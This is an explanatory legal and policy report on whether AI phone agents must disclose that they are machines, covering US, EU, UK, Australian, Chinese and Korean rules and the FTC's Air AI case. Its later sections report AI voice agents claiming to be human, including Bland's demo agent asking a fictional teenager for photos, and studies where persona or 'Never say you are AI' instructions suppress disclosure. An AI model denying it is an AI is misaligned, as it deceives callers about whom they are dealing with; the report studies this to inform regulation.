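The FCC had not finished its disclosure proposal when Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, petitioned it on August 31, 2026, to waive the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls to cellphones that use an artificial voice, including an AI voice. The waiver would apply to all such callers, not only Club for Growth, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

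The group proposed the same conditions that already apply to calls to home landlines, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Each caller could phone a number up to three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out. The conditions would not require callers to disclose their use of AI.

Club for Growth said AI would help campaigns reach more voters in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, argued in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as an update about a package. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because political speech normally receives the strongest protection. But a voter may have had no contact with the campaign, unlike a customer who has ordered a package.

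The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in 2020. Political consultants had challenged the TCPA because it let collectors of government debts make automated calls to cellphones but restricted such calls by campaigns. The Court agreed that this was unconstitutional, but it removed the exception for debt collectors and left the restriction on campaigns in place.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Rouzer (2026) objected in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a National Consumer Law Center article, that a three-call limit means little when many committees and campaigns can each make three calls. Twenty groups could make 60 calls to the same voter in a month. Rouzer also criticized a provision that would give callers ten days to honor a request to stop. That is a smaller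 problem, because the three-call limit would still apply to each caller during those days.

The petition matters to the question of deception because few other rules cover political calls. Section 5 concerns commerce, and Louisiana's law on campaign calls applies only to the voices of public figures. If the FCC granted the request, a campaign's agent could call a voter's cellphone uninvited, introduce itself as Daniel and discuss taxes with the sounds of a busy campaign office in the background. As long as the agent identified the campaign and followed the limits on calls, federal telephone law would not require the campaign to tell the voter that Daniel was software.

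The FCC could have ruled on the petition by late October, in time for the midterm elections on November 3. On October 30, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was still urging the agency to deny it. The FCC appears not to have ruled since, so campaigns still need consent to call cellphones with an AI voice.

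## What does the law require outside the United States?

In the European Union, a voice agent generally has to identify itself as an AI, whereas US federal law lets a company with the right consent phone people without that disclosure. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places this duty on the company that provides the AI system, which may not be the business making the call. EU consumer law applies to that business and may cover the agent's use of fillers and office noise as well as the failure to disclose that it is an AI.

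### A duty to design for disclosure

The official text of *Article 50*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design and develop AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. It exempts systems whose artificial nature is obvious and some law-enforcement uses.

A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that supplies an AI agent to businesses that can use it without modifying it, as many voice-agent vendors do. A business that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer. American vendors have the same duty if they sell in the EU or if people there use their system's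 output, though a customer's unforeseeable or unauthorized use shouldn't be enough on its own to create that duty.

The duty covers how the system is designed, so a vendor can't meet it by advising customers to add a disclosure. The Commission expects the system to inform people consistently, whoever deploys it. A preset like Retell AI's "AI Disclosure When Asked" would not be enough by itself.

But Article 50(1) doesn't bind the deployer. If a deployer deletes the disclosure from the agent's greeting, the vendor may have to explain why its design allowed this. A company that modifies an AI system and puts it into service under its own name can become a provider. The Commission's example involves new training data, though, and rewriting a greeting is probably too small a change to have that effect.

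The duty covers many calls that the American telephone rules miss. It applies whichever side starts the conversation, so an AI receptionist must identify itself too. People at work are also entitled to a disclosure. The Commission says that an agent that makes bookings must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, even to someone representing a business. The salon staff whom Duplex phoned in 2018 would have been entitled to both disclosures. A provider can't avoid the duty just because a human could step in during the call.

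### What the person on the line has to hear

The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". It does not accept a tone alone, a notice in the terms and conditions, or a vague reference to an "assistant".

One disclosure is usually enough. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier conversations, such as those with elderly people or about insurance, health or complaints. The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be misled or confused. Humanlike cues could trigger this last requirement. For example, if Ben hears background voices on his call with the clinic's agent and asks who else is in the office, the agent should tell him again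 that it is an AI.

The Commission also applies the rule separately to each person. If Ben hands the phone to his wife, she is entitled to her own disclosure, which she will get only if the agent detects that the speaker has changed.

None of this prohibits humanlike cues such as an "um" or background office noise. Article 50(1) regulates the failure to disclose, and the guidelines mention "human-like representations that may mislead users" only in a list of things that don't work as a disclosure.

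### When is it obvious that a caller is an AI?

A provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider has to show that it is obvious, whereas the FTC would have to prove that a call was likely to mislead. The European Commission tells providers to consider who will hear the system, how alert an average member of that audience is, and whether the voice sounds robotic or human.

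The Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It also rejects the argument that everyone now expects AI on the phone, because people can know that voice agents exist and still not recognize one, as the listening experiments suggest. A modern synthetic voice would probably fail the Commission's test even without filler words, and adding them would weaken the provider's case further.

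A mechanical voice should be more likely to qualify for the exception, but the Commission says providers can't rely on it if the public they serve includes vulnerable people who are less likely to realize they're talking to an AI. That would rule out the exception for most consumer calls, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on a reasonably observant person. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exception differently.

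A separate exemption covers systems used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can distinguish AI from humans in spoken conversation. Article 50 would therefore allow a European university to test the effect of filler words without an opening disclosure. The exemption would not cover a company that tested scripts on its customers while selling to them.

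### Dates and fines

Article 50(1) has applied since August 2, 2026, including to systems already on the market. In July, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the AI Act. It postponed many rules on high-risk AI but did not change this duty.

The omnibus did delay another part of Article 50, which requires providers to mark synthetic audio and other AI output in a form that software can read. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. People can't hear these marks during a call, so the marks don't replace a spoken disclosure.

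The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two. The omnibus extended that concession to "small mid-caps", which are too large to meet the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business. A start-up vendor with €10 million in turnover could owe up to €300,000, and a vendor with €1 billion up to €30 million.

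National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office is responsible mainly when one company provides both the system and the model it runs on. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

### Could Emily be a deep fake?

Article 50 also requires deployers to disclose deep fakes. The act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice of a real person clearly fits this definition, but "Emily" seems not to, because it resembles nobody in particular.

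The Commission's guidelines make this less certain. They treat a person or place as "existing" if it could plausibly exist, and they include realistic AI personas and voices. The deployer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, and it may be enough that the content would fool the older people in its audience. On this reading, a deployer that gives its agent a natural voice and the name Emily may be producing a deep fake that it has to disclose. But this reading stretches "existing" to exclude little beyond impossible things, such as dragons and flying humans, and a court could well reject it.

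Under the rule, AI-generated office background noise might count as a deep fake of a place, but a loop recorded in a real office would not, because it isn't AI-generated, even though both mislead the listener in the same way. The recorded loop could still matter as context, because the Commission considers the environment in which people encounter the content.

### Misleading actions and omissions

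The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the nearest European equivalent of Section 5. It bans businesses from misleading consumers, and each EU country has written it into national law. Like Section 5, it doesn't require proof of intent.

A *misleading action* gives false information, or deceives the average consumer through its overall presentation even if every stated fact is correct. It must also be likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Sounds can contribute to the overall presentation, so humanlike cues can fall under the directive independently of the AI Act.

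The deception must, however, concern a subject on the directive's list, a requirement the FTC doesn't face. The list includes the product's characteristics and price, but not expressly whether the seller's representative is human. A regulator would have to rely on broader entries, such as "the nature of the sales process" or the nature and attributes of "the trader or his agent". "This is Emily at the front desk" fits these fairly well because it describes an employee who doesn't exist, while a lone "um" fits them less well.

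A *misleading omission* leaves out, hides or delays material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The directive automatically treats some information as material if other EU law requires it in commercial communications. A regulator could argue that a caller's artificial nature is now material for this reason, because the AI Act requires its disclosure. The deployer would reasonably reply that Article 50(1) binds providers and isn't specifically about commercial communications. The regulator could still prove materiality with evidence such as the 2019 experiment on loan sales.

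The regulator doesn't necessarily have to prove that the deception caused a purchase. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that a decision to enter a shop can be a transactional decision. Staying on the line to hear a sales pitch is similar, so evidence that people hang up when told the caller is an AI would be useful. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* adds that a misleading AI practice can violate the directive without causing the significant harm that the AI Act's separate ban on manipulative AI requires.

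The closest scholarly argument concerns virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters who advertise products on social media. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that the directive already requires very humanlike influencers to disclose that they are artificial, because consumers expect an authentic recommendation. This argument applies only partly to phone calls, because an influencer seems to be sharing her own experience, while Emily may only describe a warranty. It would apply much more strongly if Emily said she had the same cover on her own car.

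The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't have helped the salon staff. It does cover debt collection, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2017.

### One sales call under EU law

Suppose Ana lives in Lyon. The warranty company phones her using a voice agent that it bought from a vendor and did not modify. The agent says, "Hi, this is Emily," plays recorded office noise and never discloses that it is an AI. Ana buys a €300 warranty.

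Ana's consent matters here too. An older EU law on electronic communications requires prior consent to marketing calls from automated systems that work without human intervention, and a voice agent appears to be such a system. *Retail & Consumer*, a guide to AI agents from the law firm Bird & Bird, likewise warns that agents must not initiate unsolicited contact.

| Rule | Who probably breaks it | Why |
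|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duty to inform | The vendor | Its design let the call proceed without a disclosure |
| AI Act, deep fakes | The warranty company, if the Commission's broad reading is right | It used a realistic synthetic persona without disclosing it |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The warranty company | The name, the noise and the silence about AI led Ana to listen and buy |
| Consent to automated marketing calls | The warranty company, unless Ana had agreed | It used an automated system to sell |

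The vendor faces fines under the AI Act, but the act gives Ana no claim for compensation. She would have to rely on French consumer law, through which the directive entitles her to a remedy from the warranty company, such as compensation or an end to the contract.

Removing the office noise would not help the vendor, since the agent still wouldn't have identified itself as an AI. It would help the warranty company only a little, because the agent would still use the name and not disclose that it is an AI. If the agent instead opened the call with "I'm an AI assistant" and kept the noise, the vendor would have met its duty. The company would risk a claim only if the noise later made Ana think that a person had taken over.

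### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act that would apply directly in every EU country. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty specific duties. The case against the warranty company would therefore rest on much the same grounds as now.

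The new duties seem less relevant to Emily. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents "acting on people's behalf" among the proposal's subjects, but an agent that shops for Ana differs from one that sells to her. The new bans on manipulative design may fit better if they extend to phone calls. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect consumers when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, so the text may change.

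### Britain and Australia

UK consumer law still bans misleading actions and omissions in terms similar to the EU's. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, advises businesses to be open about using AI where customers might assume that a human is responding, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s CMA sets AI consumer law guidance*. Businesses are responsible for what their AI does even if someone else supplied it. Not noticing that a vendor's voice agent plays office noise by default would therefore be a weak excuse for a British business. The guidance is about disclosure, but the law behind it could also cover cues that create a false impression.

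Australia relies on a broad ban on misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. The ban applies even if nobody intended to mislead, and it protects businesses as well as consumers. It could cover both the humanlike voice of "Daniel", the AI property salesman that phoned the Brisbane radio host, and its failure to say that it was an AI. As under Section 5, someone would have to show that the call as a whole was likely to mislead.

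### China and South Korea

Since 2023, China has required online services that imitate human conversation or voices to label the result conspicuously if it could confuse the public. More detailed rules followed in September 2025 that let services label audio with a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound. The EU wouldn't accept the sound alone. Both sets of Chinese rules are written for internet services, so they don't clearly cover a voice agent on an ordinary phone line.

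In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with people emotionally, including by voice. Providers would have to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. The draft was aimed mainly at AI companions, and an agent that describes a warranty probably falls outside it. A debt collector's agent that sighs and sympathizes is a closer case. Beyond disclosure, the draft would prohibit using emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions, which could restrict how a service uses humanlike cues.

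South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer products or services using generative AI must tell users in advance that the product or service uses AI, and must clearly label synthetic sound that is hard to distinguish from real sound. These duties don't restrict the use of fillers or background noise. They easily apply to an AI receptionist, because the customer is using the company's service, but someone who receives a cold call is less obviously a "user". The maximum fine for failing to give notice is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

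## How can a voice agent make clear that it is a machine?

A voice agent can say that it is a machine at the start of a call, answer honestly when someone asks, or speak in an artificial-sounding voice throughout. How well each method works depends on the listener, so a law that requires disclosure doesn't ensure that the person on the line takes it in. When Westfield Clinic's agent phones Ben, he may miss the opening statement because he is parking his car, or he may hand the phone halfway through to his wife, who didn't hear it. He may also never think to ask whether the caller is human.

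| Method | Ben misses the first sentence | His wife joins late | Ben never thinks to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Fails unless the agent repeats it | Fails unless the agent repeats it | Works if he hears it |
| Honest answer on request | Works if he asks | Works if she asks | Fails |
| Audibly artificial voice | Works if he recognizes the sound | Works if she recognizes the sound | Works if he recognizes the sound |

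### An opening statement

*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes one good way to open a call. VKL Research built an AI interviewer to phone members of a panel of American adults, who didn't know beforehand that an AI would conduct the survey. In its introduction, the interviewer told them that they were speaking with an AI and gave them the chance to stop. That offer makes the disclosure more useful because people learn what they can do about it. A clinic could instead offer a transfer to the front desk.

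People can miss an opening statement because they spend the first seconds of a call working out who is phoning and why. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) warn that labels and spoken preambles also lose their effect as people get used to them. Few callers, for example, still notice the sentence about recording calls for training purposes. They also warn that a deployer can leave out the labels and preambles.

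Westfield can improve its chances by having the agent ask for Ben, wait for his reply, and then disclose that it is an AI. The agent can also repeat the disclosure just before it asks for sensitive information, such as a date of birth. The repetition would take about two seconds, and it would reach Ben's wife when she most needed to know, even if the software hadn't detected a new speaker.

The term "AI assistant" is clearer than "virtual assistant", which is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. Retell AI's preset has the agent call itself a "virtual assistant".

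### Agents that say they are human

Disclosure on request depends on an honest answer, and people were getting dishonest ones before language models could hold a conversation. In December 2013, a friendly voice calling itself Samantha West phoned an editor at TIME to sell health insurance. Ryssdal (2013), in *Robotelemarketing takes ‘creepy’ to a whole new level*, reports that she kept repeating herself and couldn't name the vegetable in tomato soup. According to TIME's *Robot Telemarketer Employer*, when a reporter asked whether she was a robot, she replied, "No I am a real person. Maybe we have a bad connection". When the reporter then asked her to say "I'm not a robot", she said only that she was a real person.

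The company behind the calls, Premier Health Plans, said that Samantha was a soundboard, on which a worker outside the United States played audio clips to find likely buyers and pass them to American agents. If so, the denial was partly true, because a human had heard the question. TIME's reporters thought the conversations didn't sound like two people talking. Some soundboards had a key for a more honest answer, which National Law Review describes as a statement that the agent was a real person using audio clips.

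TIME asked a spokesperson for the telemarketers' trade association whether any regulation stopped robots from lying about being robots. She didn't know, and said nobody had asked her that before.

By 2024, a voice agent could hold a call without a human listening in. According to DNA India, WIRED's testers gave Bland's demonstration agent a role at a pediatric dermatology office. On their instructions, it asked an imaginary 14-year-old patient to photograph her upper thigh and upload the pictures to shared online storage, and it said that it was human. In later tests, it denied being an AI even without being told to claim it was human. GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* uses the term for AI that pretends to be human.

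Bland replied that it built its platform for businesses in controlled settings and monitored how customers used it. "We are making sure nothing unethical is happening," its head of growth told WIRED, according to VentureBeat. Monitoring might catch a customer who writes a dishonest script, but it is a weaker safeguard against an agent's unprompted denials that it is a machine, because those could occur even when the customer has good intentions.

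### Why a denial is the easiest case in law

Suppose Ana asks the warranty company's agent, "Are you a real person?" and it answers, "Yes, I am." Under the FTC's 1983 statement, the words of an express claim establish its meaning, so a regulator doesn't need a listening experiment to show what the answer conveys. The agency also presumes that express claims are material. Ana's question supports that presumption, because she probably wouldn't have asked if the answer didn't matter to her.

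A deployer also has few excuses for an agent that denies being a machine. The deployer can defend a filler word as a way of keeping the agent's turn, or a typing sound as a sign that a lookup is under way, but a false claim to be human has no such use. Deception under Section 5 doesn't require intent, so a denial that the language model made up can be as deceptive as one that somebody wrote into the script.

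Whether the denial was scripted or improvised would matter more if Ana sued for fraud. A written instruction to claim to be human would be strong evidence that the deployer knew the statement was false and wanted people to believe it. A denial that the deployer neither wrote nor expected would be weaker evidence. In both cases, Ana would have to prove that she relied on the answer and lost something.

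Evasive answers are harder to classify. Gausen and colleagues got replies such as "am I a human? That's kinda deep for me" when they tested AI models. Such a reply isn't an express claim to be human, but a regulator could call it a half-truth if office noise is playing in the background. It would still violate a law like Utah's, which requires disclosure in response to a clear question.

### How many people would ask?

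*RealityTest*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the best evidence on how people question a suspected machine. The researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries short scenarios, such as a customer-service conversation or a possible scam, each ending with a line from the other party. They asked participants what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. The participants typed or recorded 3,152 replies in five languages, which the researchers sorted by approach:

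| What people did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Asked directly ("Are you human or an AI chatbot?") | 30.9% |
| Asked about the other party's life or role ("Are you married?") | 18.0% |
| Requested something that might expose an AI ("Can we video call?") | 10.7% |
| Tried a trick that works on language models | 3.2% |
| Didn't explicitly probe | 37.3% |

Some people in the last group misunderstood the task and described what they would do, such as asking if it was an AI. The true share of direct questions among people trying to find out may therefore be a little above 31%. But unlike Ben, everyone in the study was told to find out. On ordinary calls, the share who ask directly is probably much lower.

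People also asked directly whether they were talking to a machine least often in scenarios that involved deception, such as scams and dating, and most often in customer service scenarios. On a dating app, the question might offend a real match. A law that requires a voice agent to disclose that it is a machine only when asked therefore protects people least in the situations where they have most to lose.

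Indirect questions are another problem for such laws. Someone who suspects that a caller is a machine might reasonably ask "Are you married?", but that is not the clear request that Utah requires. The agent could answer that it is single without having to disclose that it is a machine. The FTC could still treat that answer as a false statement, because software has no marital status and the answer implies that the caller is a person.

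### How often do models answer honestly?

The *RealityTest* researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models the direct questions. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, but didn't tell it whether to disclose that it was an AI. The text models disclosed this in response to 8 to 92% of the questions, depending on the model, and the speech models in response to 10 to 57%. The researchers also counted evasions as failures, so the remaining answers weren't all lies.

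Disclosure rates could differ widely between models from the same company. GPT-4o disclosed that it was a machine in 13% of its text answers, compared with 86% for GPT-5.1. Newer models did not always disclose more often, however. GPT-Live came out too late to be tested, and it or other recent speech models may do so more often.

For speech, the way people asked explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (37% against 10%). A deployer that tests its agent only with "Are you an AI?" could therefore get a perfect result and still mislead customers who ask in their own words. Conversation length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more often in one scenario and less often in another.

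Instructions had the largest effect. The researchers took the three best models of each kind and changed only what the instructions said:

| Instructions | Direct questions that led to disclosure |
|---|---|
| No role | 75–91% |
| A role, such as customer-service agent | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered honestly about being a machine almost 90% of the time when it had no assigned role, but less than 5% of the time when a sentence from the deployer banned such answers. That one sentence undid most of whatever the developer had done to make the model answer honestly.

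Together, these results give a rough estimate of how many people an on-request rule would inform if deployers left the answer to the model. Of 100 people who wanted to know what they were talking to, about 31 would ask directly. The best speech model would give a straight answer to about 18 of them, and the worst to about three. With the ban in place, even a model that disclosed 27% of the time would inform only about eight. The estimate assumes that people on real calls would behave as they did in the study, and it excludes those who never wondered.

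### Why a persona makes an agent less likely to disclose

Gausen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *RealityTest*, had run a simpler test earlier in 2026. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times, and also tested two of the models by voice. Most text models disclosed that they were machines almost every time when their instructions described a helpful assistant, but most did so less than half the time when the instructions merely described a 20-year-old woman called Jane.

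Jane's instructions did not tell the model to hide that it was an AI. A deployer that names its agent Emily, gives her a front-desk job and describes her as cheerful may therefore get an agent that claims to be human, even if the deployer never asked for one. Emily's name gives callers a false impression at the start of the call and makes them less likely to get the truth if they ask. Jean Burgess makes a similar point about "Daniel", the AI property salesman. According to the ADM+S Centre, she believes that instructions to stay in role and steer the conversation back to the sale can make it hard for an agent to identify itself when someone asks.

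Explicitly telling text models not to admit to being an AI reduced disclosure to below 1.5% in every model that Gausen and colleagues tested. When they added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the same instructions, disclosure stayed below 25%. A vendor therefore can't reliably protect callers by adding a one-sentence disclosure instruction to a customer's prompt.

The two studies found different effects of speech on disclosure. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often by voice than in text, while *RealityTest* found slightly lower disclosure rates in speech for all four models it tested both ways. *RealityTest* used different questions for speech and text, so neither result is conclusive.

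### Can developers make the answer reliable?

Gausen and colleagues argue that every conversational AI should disclose that it is an AI when someone asks directly, whatever role it is playing. They distinguish an AI's identity from its role. An agent may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" because it can tutor, but it can't truthfully answer yes to "Are you a human?" They see disclosure on request as a minimum that is workable for all uses, including role-play, where constant reminders would spoil what the user wants.

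The paper's best argument for building disclosure into the model is that phone calls have no screen on which to show a label, and deployers can omit a spoken one. But its results show that deployers can currently stop a model from answering honestly when asked if it is a machine almost as easily. The paper therefore recommends that developers train models to treat disclosure as a fixed rule that deployers can't override, even though they can change an agent's style.

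They also suggest a filter that detects questions about identity and either answers them or blocks evasive answers. This seems well suited to voice agents built as a cascade, because they already convert the caller's speech to text. A vendor could check that text for the question and play a fixed reply instead of relying on the language model to answer. The filter would still miss some unusual phrasings, and it would help only if deployers couldn't switch it off.

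A simpler idea is a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that people could say to make any AI identify itself. Gausen and colleagues reject it because people would have to know the phrase, an English phrase would suit only some of them, and anyone trying to defeat the protection would know what to block.

A duty to disclose on request that an agent is an AI is useful, but it shouldn't be the only duty legislators impose. It covers the worst conduct, and regulators can enforce it cheaply by phoning an agent and asking in twenty different ways whether it is an AI. Reading the agent's instructions wouldn't be enough, because an agent can deny being an AI even when nobody told it to. But as Gausen and colleagues accept, better answers won't help people who don't ask.

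### A voice that stays artificial

Callers used to be able to hear that a voice was synthetic. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* lists robotic timbre and unnatural rhythm among the faults that once made such voices recognizable. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose making all talking AIs sound robotic again with a ring modulator, the effect that produced the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*.

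A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying two tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

cos(2πat) × cos(2πbt) = ½ cos(2π(a − b)t) + ½ cos(2π(a + b)t)

Here *a* is a frequency in the voice, *b* is the modulator's frequency and *t* is time. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz also contains tones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. A 30 Hz modulator turns the 400 Hz tone into tones at 370 and 430 Hz. These don't fit the regular spacing of tones in a human voice, so the result sounds metallic. A phone line carries a 30 Hz tone poorly, but it can carry the new tones around 400 Hz, so the effect should survive a call.

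Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. They made their samples with a 50-line program written by an AI. The effect works in real time and in any language. It marks even a second of speech, so Ben would still hear it after he had parked, and his wife would hear it when she took the phone.

Two political campaigns had already used voices that were meant to sound artificial. In December 2023 an AI called Ashley phoned thousands of Pennsylvania voters for a congressional candidate. The calls began, "Hello. My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer", and the voice was slightly metallic to remind people what they were talking to, according to PoliticsPA. No law required either measure, but Ashley's makers chose both, according to the Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world’s first AI political campaign caller* (2023).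 One voter, David Fish, could tell instantly that Ashley wasn't human but enjoyed the call and liked that "it identified itself as AI and didn't try to fool me". Fish is only one voter, but his reaction suggests that an artificial voice need not make people hang up. A few months later a California candidate used a similar agent, which also announced that it was an AI, according to Dawn's *AI bot ‘Jennifer’ calling California voters for Congress hopeful* (2024).

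### Would people understand it?

Schneier and Raghavan write that ring modulation doesn't affect intelligibility, but some of the first people to hear their samples disagreed. A reader of Schneier on Security with slightly poor hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand. Another warned that the effect makes listening more tiring and that some people with hearing problems would find the speech nearly impossible to follow. A third said that listening through headphones hurt.

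The strongest sample used a setting of 40%, twice the proposed minimum, and a few blog comments are weak evidence. But many of a clinic's patients are old, and a disclosure that keeps them from understanding an appointment time would do more harm than good. Someone should test the weaker settings with older listeners over real phone lines before any law requires them.

Synthetic speech can be perfectly intelligible while lacking human expression, as *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* notes. Its listeners rated how mechanical a voice sounded separately from how easy it was to understand. One of Schneier's readers proposed making AI voices duller than average instead of distorting them. But some people also sound dull, and the listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* mistook several monotone recordings of people for AI. If flatness became the accepted mark of a machine, people with flat voices might have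 to keep explaining that they are human.

Listeners may also fail to recognize the sound as a sign of a machine. Several readers thought the samples sounded like poor compression or a failing connection, not like a robot. This matters more on the phone than on a podcast, because people are used to bad lines. Samantha West's excuse was "Maybe we have a bad connection." Schneier and Raghavan expect the public to learn the sound quickly, which is plausible if every large vendor uses the same one. Until then, the agent would need to explain the sound in words.

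The proposal could also hurt people who can't speak and use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. If people learn that a metallic voice means a machine, they may hang up on these callers. A rule would need an exception for them, like the one in the FCC's proposed telephone rules.

Schneier and Raghavan concede that criminals would ignore the rule, but they argue that a standard could still cover most calls because most AI speech will come from a few large companies. One reader raised a better objection, that restricting honest companies would leave people more vulnerable to dishonest ones. If legitimate AI always sounds robotic, people may trust a natural voice too much, which would help a scammer with a good synthesizer. Spoken disclosures carry some of the same risk, since people may come to assume that a caller who doesn't mention AI is human.

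But an artificial voice could let an ordinary business keep many of the cues that make conversation easier, an advantage the debate has mostly missed. An "um" in a metallic voice still signals that an answer is coming, but it is much less likely to persuade Ben that a person is searching a calendar. The truck drivers in China kept responding to fillers after the agent had disclosed that it was an AI, so the cues may be useful even without the false impression.

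### Combining the methods

An opening disclosure and an honest answer on request each reach most of the people the other misses. Neither reaches someone who doesn't hear the opening and never thinks to ask, such as Ben's wife when she takes the phone. An artificial-sounding voice could alert her, but a deployer that considers the sound too harsh can instead repeat the disclosure before the agent asks for personal information or agreement to pay.

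The agent's instructions should match what it discloses. If Westfield's agent opens with "I'm an AI assistant" but its instructions describe Emily, a warm woman who has worked at the clinic for years, a patient who missed the opening may ask whether Emily is human and be told yes. The clinic would do better to describe the agent as software from the first line of its instructions and to test it with questions in patients' own words.

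## Whom have enforcers pursued, and could the designer be liable?

Several companies usually contribute to a voice agent that passes for a person. One builds the speech model, a vendor offers office noise as a setting, and a deployer turns that setting on. The EU's AI Act makes the provider responsible for designing the agent so that it discloses that it is an AI. The main American laws are aimed at the business that makes or answers the call, so an enforcer pursuing the designer would usually have to rely on general deception law. The FTC has sued a vendor that advertised a human-sounding phone agent, but for other reasons.

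### Air AI

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, five related companies and their three owners in federal court in Arizona. Air AI sold software that was supposed to do the work of a sales team. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company promised phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes that "sound like a REAL human". One of its videos compared the software with an average salesperson, who takes vacations, burns out and leaves after a year and a half.

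The FTC brought four counts:

- Air AI made false or unsupported claims about how much its customers would earn.
- It guaranteed refunds that it rarely paid.
- It misrepresented its services, refunds and earnings potential, in violation of the Telemarketing Sales Rule.
- It sold licenses to resell the software without the paperwork that the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule requires, and made earnings and refund claims that the rule forbids.

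None of the counts concerns how human the agent sounds. The FTC quoted the "REAL human" line as an example of what Air AI promised its customers, many of them small-business owners. Customers paid as much as $100,000 each, and the FTC put their total losses at about $19 million. The case was about protecting these customers, not the people the software would phone.

The FTC objected that the software barely worked. One customer spent months building a test agent for a construction company. The agent read out parts of the script it wasn't meant to say, hung up on people just after they answered, and made up answers. On this theory, a robotic voice might have strengthened the case, because customers would have paid for a human-sounding voice they didn't get. The theory doesn't cover people who are fooled by an agent that works.

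Air AI settled in March 2026. The FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets an $18 million judgment but suspends all except $50,000 of it, provided the defendants told the truth about their finances. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bans them from selling business opportunities, but its main prohibitions don't mention human-sounding voices.

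The order could still restrict how they use voice agents. It forbids them to make, or cause others to make, a phone call with a false or misleading statement that induces someone to pay. If they phoned Ana with an agent that claimed to be a real person and sold her a warranty, the FTC could ask the court to punish them for breaking the order. Under the order's definition of a clear disclosure, a spoken disclosure must be easy to hear, and nothing else in the communication may contradict it. That definition applies to disclosures about matters such as typical earnings, but it suggests how the FTC might judge an agent that says "I'm an AI assistant" over the sound of a busy office.

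DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, counts the case against Air AI as the FTC's twelfth since 2024 over misleading claims about AI products, and says it may be the first over a claim that AI could replace employees. Most such cases protect the customers who buy the AI. Ana and Ben didn't buy the agents that phoned them, and nobody made them any promises about AI.

### Suits over other AI voices

At least four private plaintiffs sued Air AI in 2024, before the FTC did. They too complained about its marketing and sales. In at least three of the cases, the defendants didn't respond.

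In the best-known case of a deceptive AI voice, calls imitating President Biden reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for faking the number that appeared on voters' phones, rather than for the imitation. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

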